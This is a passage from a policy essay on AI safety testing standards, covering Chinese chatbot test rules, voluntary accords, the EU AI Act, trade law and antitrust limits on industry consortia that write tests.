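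SC 42 is working on a series of standards for testing AI, numbered 42119. An overview appeared in 2025, and further parts deal with red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, and with systems that write text in response to prompts. Standards of this type describe how to plan, run and document a test, but they don't supply 1,000 hidden prompts or set a limit on violations.

ISO standards usually take about three years to develop. This doesn't matter much for vocabulary or reporting formats, which change slowly, but it would be a serious problem for a set of jailbreaks, which could be outdated by the time the standard was published. It would make sense for ISO/IEC to standardize the vocabulary and reporting formats while a consortium keeps replacing the prompts. Appia's plan to build on ISO/IEC standards goes in this direction.

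China's AI Industry Alliance published voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and 17 companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They promised, among other things, to have safety teams and to test their models by attacking them before release. These promises resemble those American companies made to the White House and at Seoul. The alliance has also been involved in a Chinese safety benchmark, and a government ministry issued a benchmark in 2026.

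Chinese companies also have to pass official tests at home. A 2024 technical document for public chatbots calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers have to be acceptable. The chatbot should also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. AILuminate has no equivalent of the 5 per cent limit, so the Chinese test is better at catching a chatbot that refuses everything.

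Other countries could use the method but not all of the content, because the first risks on the Chinese list are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A chatbot that discussed Chinese politics freely could fail a test in Beijing and pass one in London. Western and Chinese bodies could share the format, the rule on refusals and perhaps the questions about nerve gas, while keeping separate lists for political speech. This baseline would be modest but would cover some of the worst harms.

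Chinese developers have little reason to take a Western consortium's test, such as AILuminate, in addition to China's own. China's regulator can keep an unregistered chatbot off the domestic market, but skipping AILuminate has no comparable consequence. This might change if export customers, such as hospitals in Malaysia or Brazil, required the same label from every supplier, because Chinese companies would then need it to sell to them.

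### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news of the planned authority, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to police themselves with internal controls and outside auditors. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had publicly opposed further AI regulation. The joining condition would predict this, because the executive order might eventually have delayed their products, while the accord lets each company choose its auditor and contains no penalty that would block a release.

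CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies and the White House agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for keeping models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

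The accord's deadlines give it more substance than most voluntary promises, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Each company also writes its own standards, so the six companies may write six different ones, and an auditor could truthfully report that all six comply. The accord therefore creates demand for a common test, which may be its most useful effect.

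Paying the auditor may also create problems. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. The article is a hostile opinion piece that describes Anthropic's proposals as a way to form a cartel, but its point about money is fair. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one customer has a strong incentive not to upset it, and the auditors in Gujarat skewed their reports for far less money.

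A different group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026: Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, together with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists promises to allow some independent testing, to disclose what frontier models can do, and to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the promises. Others can still sign.

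The Paris call is closer to a common baseline than the accord is, because it commits its signatories to common standards, though it doesn't name any. If the signatories picked an existing test and the six governments wrote it into their rules or guidance, that would be more than enough to meet the check on regulators.

### What the laboratories think of voluntary rules

The heads of the companies that would have to comply have become doubtful about voluntary rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the most detailed reasons. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, which had mainly supported transparency laws, called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block a dangerous model. The rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either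 earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These criteria define "frontier developer", which the planned authority has not yet done, although Anthropic expects the 10²⁵ threshold to become outdated.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) still defends voluntary action. Amodei argues that companies copy one another's good practices because they compete for employees and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the result a race to the top and considers it very strong.

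The joining condition counted only customers and sanctions. It should also include this mechanism, since a few hundred researchers can matter more to an AI company than many thousands of customers. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, though OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The mechanism also requires recruits who care about safety and companies that compete for them, so it wouldn't affect a developer in Shenzhen that never interviews the same people.

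Amodei doesn't think the race to the top is enough. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successor, and limits on capabilities that outrun safeguards. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he writes, as quoted in *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his reason is that a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, and he compares AI to aviation and medicines, where compliance is compulsory.

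How strong this argument is depends on the harm. A voluntary baseline can be useful against fraud without covering everyone, because customers are better off if nine chatbots out of ten refuse to help with it than if none do. But if one model out of ten helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the other nine refusals do little good, as when one company rejects a DNA order and another fills it.

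Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. This gap fits the costly-safety game, in which a company that supports a rule goes only part of the way while its competitors are free to skip it. Anthropic may also want to start small, since it describes its measures as experiments. It has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, so it is willing to accept some of the disadvantage of delay.

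The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that companies can't be left to regulate themselves but doubts that Amodei's law would be much stricter. The main developers already test their models and let others test them, and he doesn't see what would happen after a bad result. He thinks any company could game a risk report. He also says that the evaluators now inside the companies have less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets. These objections apply equally to a voluntary baseline, which would bind companies even less than a law.

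Other companies have moved in the same direction. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new step. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was no path forward without regulation, according to Ya Libnan. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to several of the voluntary bodies, and OpenAI sees Appia and national institutions such as CAISI as complementary.

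Companies risk little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon, so these statements don't prove that they would welcome one. The statements are better evidence that the people who know the voluntary bodies best, and whose companies fund some of them, don't expect those bodies to bind everyone.

### Are the bodies converging?

In theory, the bodies fit together quite well. ISO/IEC could supply the vocabulary, and the network of institutes could supply the measurement methods. MLCommons could then supply a test for chatbots, Appia could set the criteria for assessing whole products, and the new authority could provide the certified auditors. Many of the same companies would be involved across these bodies. Google, for example, backs the MLCommons programme, belongs to Appia, is planning the authority and has signed the accord.

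But the bodies' work also overlaps, mostly where a developer could gain from choosing between them. Appia will set criteria for assessors, and the authority wants to certify auditors, who might use different criteria. MLCommons, CAISI and possibly the authority will all test models. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts that well-known developers will use such choices to find a friendly certifier, and customers would have trouble telling the badges apart.

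Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in mid-2027 and sells it to hospitals in Canada, Singapore and the United States. The developer might need an AILuminate label for one customer, Appia evidence for another, an auditor's report under the accord, and an independent test under the Paris call. If all four schemes accepted the same 1,000 prompts and the same description of the system, the extra work would be small. Otherwise the developer would have to pay for four assessments, which a smaller competitor might not be able to afford.

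The political divisions are deeper than the technical ones. The accord is American, and the Paris call includes neither the United States nor China. Google signed the accord but not the Paris call, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Meta is in the accord but not in Appia's initial membership or the first round planned for the authority. Chinese companies have their own commitments and tests. SC 42 is the only one of these forums where China and the United States both vote on standards, and it moves too slowly to maintain a test.

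The bodies are converging on how to describe a test but still disagree widely about who has to pass one. This matches the prediction that companies agree on formats sooner than on pass levels. If one body accepted another's results, that would be a good early sign of further convergence. Appia could, for instance, count an official AILuminate result as evidence for one of its modules, since Google and Microsoft support both projects. The Linux Foundation named ISO/IEC among Appia's foundations when it launched the project in June, but didn't mention MLCommons.

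## How regulators adopt private standards and what competition law allows

None of these bodies can make its own test compulsory, but a government can, as American states did with the boiler code. The law sets conditions on which private standards a regulator may adopt, and it limits what competitors may agree to while writing one.

### Adoption by American agencies

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. An agency may use something else if a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's *Revised Circular A-119*, "use" includes writing a standard into a regulation or a purchase contract. An agency that buys chatbots could therefore require a result on a consortium's test without waiting for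 a new law.

A consortium would probably struggle most with balance, one of the five attributes of a consensus body. The circular requires meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, where only developers vote, would fail this requirement. MLCommons or Appia might meet it if hospitals, insurers and testing companies had real votes.

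Even if a consortium doesn't qualify as a consensus body, an agency could use its test for now because no suitable consensus standard exists. No consensus body has yet published anything like 1,000 hidden prompts for chatbots.

Two practical conditions may be harder to meet. Agencies have to consider whether the people affected can read the standard, for example through free online access from its publisher while a proposed rule is open for public comment. Hidden prompts are deliberately kept from the public, but a consortium could publish everything else, including the definitions of harm, the scoring rule, the judge's error rates and a sample of prompts. That might be enough, since the circular says that lacking one such factor should not by itself rule out a standard.

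The other condition is speed. An agency normally writes a particular edition of a standard into its regulation and has to change the regulation to adopt a newer edition. Under the circular, reviews would come every three to five years, and developers would replace their models several times between them. The agency can't promise to accept whatever the consortium publishes next, because American courts limit how much government power a private body can exercise unsupervised. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

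An agency could avoid much of this by regulating the result. The circular prefers performance standards, which state what a product must achieve but not how. A rule could set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and let the agency keep a separate list of acceptable tests, which would be easier to update than the rule.

### Harmonised standards and the European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties, such as making high-risk systems accurate and robust, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers.

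Only three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can write EU harmonised standards, so an AI consortium can't, however open it is. Since 2022, EU law has also reserved the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission for national standards bodies, partly to limit the influence of companies from outside Europe. A consortium can still offer its work to the three organisations or send experts to their committees.

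In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The EU then postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the standards remain late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

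Secret test prompts could also make it harder for EU regulators to adopt a standard. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards are part of EU law. A standard that depended on a secret list of prompts might not meet this requirement, though one that described a testing method could.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use their adherence to the code to show that they meet their duties under the act, although this doesn't create a full presumption of conformity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer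 was among the first signatories.

The code requires developers of the most powerful models to test for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It usually expects them to involve outside evaluators. But developers mostly choose their own tests and set their own limits. A consortium could fill this gap with common tests much sooner than it could influence a harmonised standard, since a signatory could cite them in its next report to the Commission. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so developers have some reason to prefer a test it has already accepted from others.

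### What trade law counts as international

A standard can also gain force through the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a country's regulation follows an international standard for a purpose such as safety, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

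The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Coherence means avoiding overlap with other international standards, which would be difficult in AI safety testing because the field has many rival bodies.

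In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a "dolphin-safe" definition for tuna, from a treaty among countries mostly in the Americas, was not an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would fail the same test if its founders chose its members. MLCommons is more open, but a Kenyan regulator may not be reassured by the option to pay for membership of a body dominated by US companies.

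Governments disagree about how much this matters. The United States looks at how a standards body works and, as OMB notes, does not distinguish between bodies by location. The EU has traditionally favoured ISO and IEC, where countries vote. The WTO is unlikely to settle the question soon, because its Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. The agreement covers goods, but a chatbot that a customer uses over the internet may legally be a service, for which the rules on standards are weaker.

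Trade law still discourages countries from discriminating against foreign products. US law also forbids agencies from using standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce, and imported products must be treated no less favourably than domestic ones. If an American agency required a test that Chinese developers could not take, the requirement could be challenged, although governments can often invoke national security.

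### How private accounting rules became law

The International Accounting Standards Board is probably the best example of a private body whose rules became law around the world. It decides, for instance, how a company should value a loan that the borrower may never repay. If one company records such a loan at its full value and another at half, investors can't compare their profits.

Professional accounting bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973. For years its standards had little force and often allowed several treatments of the same transaction, because members could agree on a list of options more easily than on one rule. In the 1990s the committee worked on a stricter core set with the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which represents the world's securities regulators. In 2000 that organisation recommended that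 its members accept these standards from multinational companies. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board, made up mostly of full-time experts and overseen by a private foundation, replaced the part-time committee.

The EU made the decisive move in 2002, when it required listed companies to use the international accounting standards in their group accounts from 2005. It wanted one set of rules for its capital market, but its member states had different national traditions. Many large European companies had begun using American rules, over which Europe had no influence. Adopting the international standards let the EU avoid choosing between, say, German and British rules, or relying on American ones. Australia adopted the standards at about the same time, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for all or most listed companies.

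The EU still examines each new standard and adopts it only if it meets certain conditions, including serving the European public good. In 2004 it left out parts of a standard on financial instruments after banks and some governments objected. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European leaders wanted banks to be able to move some assets into categories where falling market prices would reduce reported profits less. Facing the threat of another exception, the board changed its rules within days and skipped its normal public consultation. The next year, the foundation set up a monitoring board of public authorities, partly to make the private rule-makers more accountable.

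The United States accepts international accounting standards from foreign companies but still requires domestic companies to use American ones. The American and international accounting boards agreed in 2002 to bring their rules closer together, and from late 2007 the SEC let foreign companies file accounts under the international standards without reconciling them to American ones. The SEC considered extending this to domestic companies, but its staff ended a long study in 2012 without recommending adoption. American companies already had a detailed set of rules from a private American board, and switching would have been expensive.

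Japan lets companies choose the international accounting standards, while China and India have written national standards that are close to them. This is about as much acceptance as an AI baseline could realistically get. The first accounts that European companies had to prepare under the standards came more than thirty years after the committee was founded.

The same accounting standard also produced different results in different countries. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found in 2013 that after European companies switched to it, their shares became easier to trade mainly in five countries that had strengthened enforcement at the same time. There was little benefit elsewhere, so the improvement may have come from the enforcement rather than the standard.

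Like the accounting board of the 1990s, AI testing bodies face many governments that need rules and don't want to import them from Washington or Beijing. But accounting had advantages that AI lacks. Companies already had to publish accounts, auditors already checked them, and a standard on loans could remain useful for ten years. The EU often takes about a year to examine a new accounting standard, which would be far too slow for a set of jailbreak prompts.

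### Laws that need a test

Governments that rely on voluntary access can lose it whenever a developer changes its mind. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate says was a first for a major model. Several legislatures have begun to write duties into law instead. The lawyer Jonathan Tam summarises the American state laws, and the table adds the main bills and the Australian plan.

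| Law or proposal | Status | Main demand | What it leaves for a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Which tests to run and what counts as passing |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Much the same |
| Illinois law | Audits start in 2028 | A yearly independent compliance audit | How auditors check compliance, and possibly against what |
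| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025 | Private bodies, approved by the state, that certify developers | Each body's own tests and limits |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025 | A state register of AI auditors | What the auditors measure |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill from July 2026, revised in November | Review by independent verification organisations | The verification method |
| Australian AI Standards | Government proposal from November 2026 | Independent evaluation, security controls, incident reports and more | Nearly all technical detail |

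SB 53 leaves room for a private baseline and gives developers some reason to use one. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations has to explain how its safety framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. The developer can meet these duties without using anyone else's test, but because it has to describe its approach publicly, journalists and competitors could ask why it ignored a test that everyone else used.

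An early version of SB 813 offered developers more. If an approved private body had certified a developer's model, the developer could use the certificate as a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. Suppose the developer in the joining condition's first example had a 5 per cent chance of losing a $400 million lawsuit. A complete defence would be worth $20 million, turning its $14 million loss from complying into a $6 million gain. Such a defence could therefore persuade a developer to comply when customer demand alone would not. It could also harm victims if certifiers competed for developers' fees by being lenient, which is the danger Lerner and Tirole described. The bill didn't become law in 2025.

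AB 1405, which also failed to become law that year, would have let the public report misconduct by auditors and restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. California may return to both ideas, since an executive order of 18 September 2026 required an expert group to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months.

The Illinois audits will be worth more if compliance includes passing a common test, not only following the company's own framework.

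The federal FRONTIER Act would make separate organisations responsible for checking developers. A new under secretary of commerce would license them, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). As first introduced, the bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A revised outline from 19 November sets a federal minimum and generally keeps state laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). A consortium would prefer one federal rule that names its test, but it might find it easier to get three states to name the test separately.

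Senate negotiators have discussed another approach, in which developers would have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters, which reported the talks in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), could not determine what would count as reasonable. In an ordinary negligence case, American courts look at what the industry normally does, so a widely used test could help define "reasonable". But following industry custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer that passed a weak baseline could lose in court for the same reason.

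Australia's plan is the least detailed, but it would require companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. That should appeal to a consortium, because it might let the new regulator replace a test without going back to parliament. Piper Alderman lists what is still undecided, including which companies count as frontier developers and how evaluators will get access without exposing trade secrets. The announcement also leaves open whether the government could use what a company discloses to penalise it. This matters for testing as much as for incident reports, because a developer that can be fined for a bad result but not for skipping the test has a reason to skip it.

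### What competitors may agree

Tests written by competitors raise an antitrust problem because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to keep out a rival. American law treats some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning a court won't consider whether they had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing their effects on competition.

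Hovenkamp explains that the Supreme Court was once very suspicious of private safety standards, but that courts now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason and usually approve it. His main example is *Eliason*, where a commercial refrigerator manufacturer unsuccessfully challenged a private body that had rejected its design. The standards gave manufacturers objective requirements before they sold a product, and states could use them when writing their own rules. To win, a challenger had to show discrimination or conduct that was manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

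An AI consortium that published clear rules and applied them equally would be in a similar position to the refrigerator body. A large consortium would find it harder to argue that it lacked market power, since a body covering a whole industry typically has it, as Hovenkamp notes. Its defence would have to rest on the quality and fairness of the standard.

The Supreme Court case *Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how the process can go wrong. Hydrolevel made a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, and it had begun to take customers from the market leader. The market leader's vice-president was a senior volunteer on the committee that interpreted ASME's boiler code. He helped draft an inquiry to ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman helped prepare an answer that implied they were unsafe. The market leader's salesmen showed the answer to customers.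 ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it, but the Court held it liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. An AI consortium could face the same problem if an engineer from one developer wrote an official-looking opinion on a rival's test result.

In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel companies corrupted a vote on a standard. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many local governments adopt. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, which threatened the makers of steel tubing. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) reports that the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The companies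 paid over $100,000 for fees and travel, and group leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

Companies are generally free to lobby the government, even for a law that would ruin a competitor. Allied Tube argued that this freedom also covered influencing a code that governments routinely adopt. The Court disagreed because the association that wrote the code was private and its voters had a financial interest in the outcome. AI developers therefore can't assume that their votes in a consortium are protected as lobbying is, just because a regulator may later adopt the test.

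The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust law. Courts judge a qualifying body's standard-setting under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition. A body that notifies the authorities also avoids treble damages, which are three times the loss caused. The act doesn't protect member companies, and it covers only bodies with the five attributes of a consensus body, so a consortium controlled by developers might get no protection.

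The malware-testing association AMTSO faced this problem in 2018, when NSS Labs, a company that tests security software, sued it and several of its members. NSS Labs alleged that they had designed a testing standard that disadvantaged some testers and had then refused to deal with testers who didn't follow it. Because most members sold the software being tested, the Justice Department doubted that the association was balanced enough to qualify for protection under the 2004 act. An AI consortium that told evaluators how to test its members' models could face the same claim.

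Contreras argues that balance doesn't require fixed quotas. Packing a meeting with paid voters is illegal for everyone. Domination by one group is not illegal in itself, but a body that allows it may lose the benefits of the act. Quotas can achieve little if small groups of industry experts do the real drafting. The IETF has no formal balance rule and relies on being open to anyone.

The table applies these principles to agreements that AI developers might make. The risk ratings are rough judgements, because no court has ruled on such an agreement.

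| Agreement | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Use the same prompts and scoring rule | Low, if the rules are objective and rivals can take the test |
| Withhold one's own model if it fails | Moderate, and lower if the pass level has a good safety reason |
| Ask cloud providers to refuse companies that skip the test | High, because it may be a boycott |
| Delay every new model by six months, whatever the test shows | High, because competitors would be restricting output |
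| Discuss prices at a committee meeting | Very high |

Companies that agree on a safety baseline can also break competition law if they agree not to exceed it. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar scheme with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. Their engineers had met legitimately to discuss a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, but the companies also agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing not to test beyond the baseline. A consortium would reduce this legal risk by stating in its rules that members may do more testing and advertise it.

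### The request for an exemption

The law already allows a properly run consortium to write tests, so it isn't obvious why AI companies need special protection. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September 2026 so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

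Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced a bill in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Schiff, 2026) says companies could share information and assistance on threats such as the theft of models or their use as weapons. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and they would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the yearly defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

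According to the legislative tracking site PolicyRisk, the bill would cover agreements to delay or limit AI as well as information sharing, though courts could stop any conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks. The bill could protect the hardest part of a baseline, an agreement to hold back a model that fails. But the exemption is about national security, and Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presented it mainly as a defence against China. It might cover a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but probably not a test for bad medical advice.

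The best argument for the exemption is that uncertainty may deter companies from even lawful cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise against joining a testing committee if there is even a small chance of treble damages. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 2004. But Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, so fear of antitrust law hasn't stopped them from discussing close cooperation. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. That would be a sensible first step for a consortium, since the department would see the actual rules.

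### Would a baseline protect the leading companies?

Critics fear that large AI companies will use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Aiden Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them, The Straits Times reported. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also worried that an exemption would strengthen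 the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

A $500,000 audit costs 5 per cent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but only 0.005 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A leading developer might therefore welcome an expensive test even if it did nothing for safety, because it would burden smaller rivals more. It could also favour rules that its own products already satisfy. For example, if a test required developers to control every copy of a model, no developer of open models could pass, regardless of how dangerous its models were.

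The usual reply is to exempt small companies. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to companies above a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would vary its audits with a company's revenue and resources. This addresses the cost but not Gomez's question of who writes the rules. A revenue threshold also suits some harms better than others, because a small company with a very capable model could still help someone build a weapon.

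Another reply is that the critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, and a developer that dislikes testing has a reason to call it a cartel. Gomez's objection is still a good one, because the remedy it implies would be easy to adopt. A consortium could give smaller developers, customers and outside experts enough votes to block the largest companies, charge fees according to revenue, and let anyone take the test. It could also require a written safety reason for every rule that excludes a type of product, which would help it defend the rule against a challenge under *Allied Tube*. Two months after Gomez's attack, Cohere signed the Paris call, which promises common technical standards, and this suggests that it would accept common rules on terms like these.
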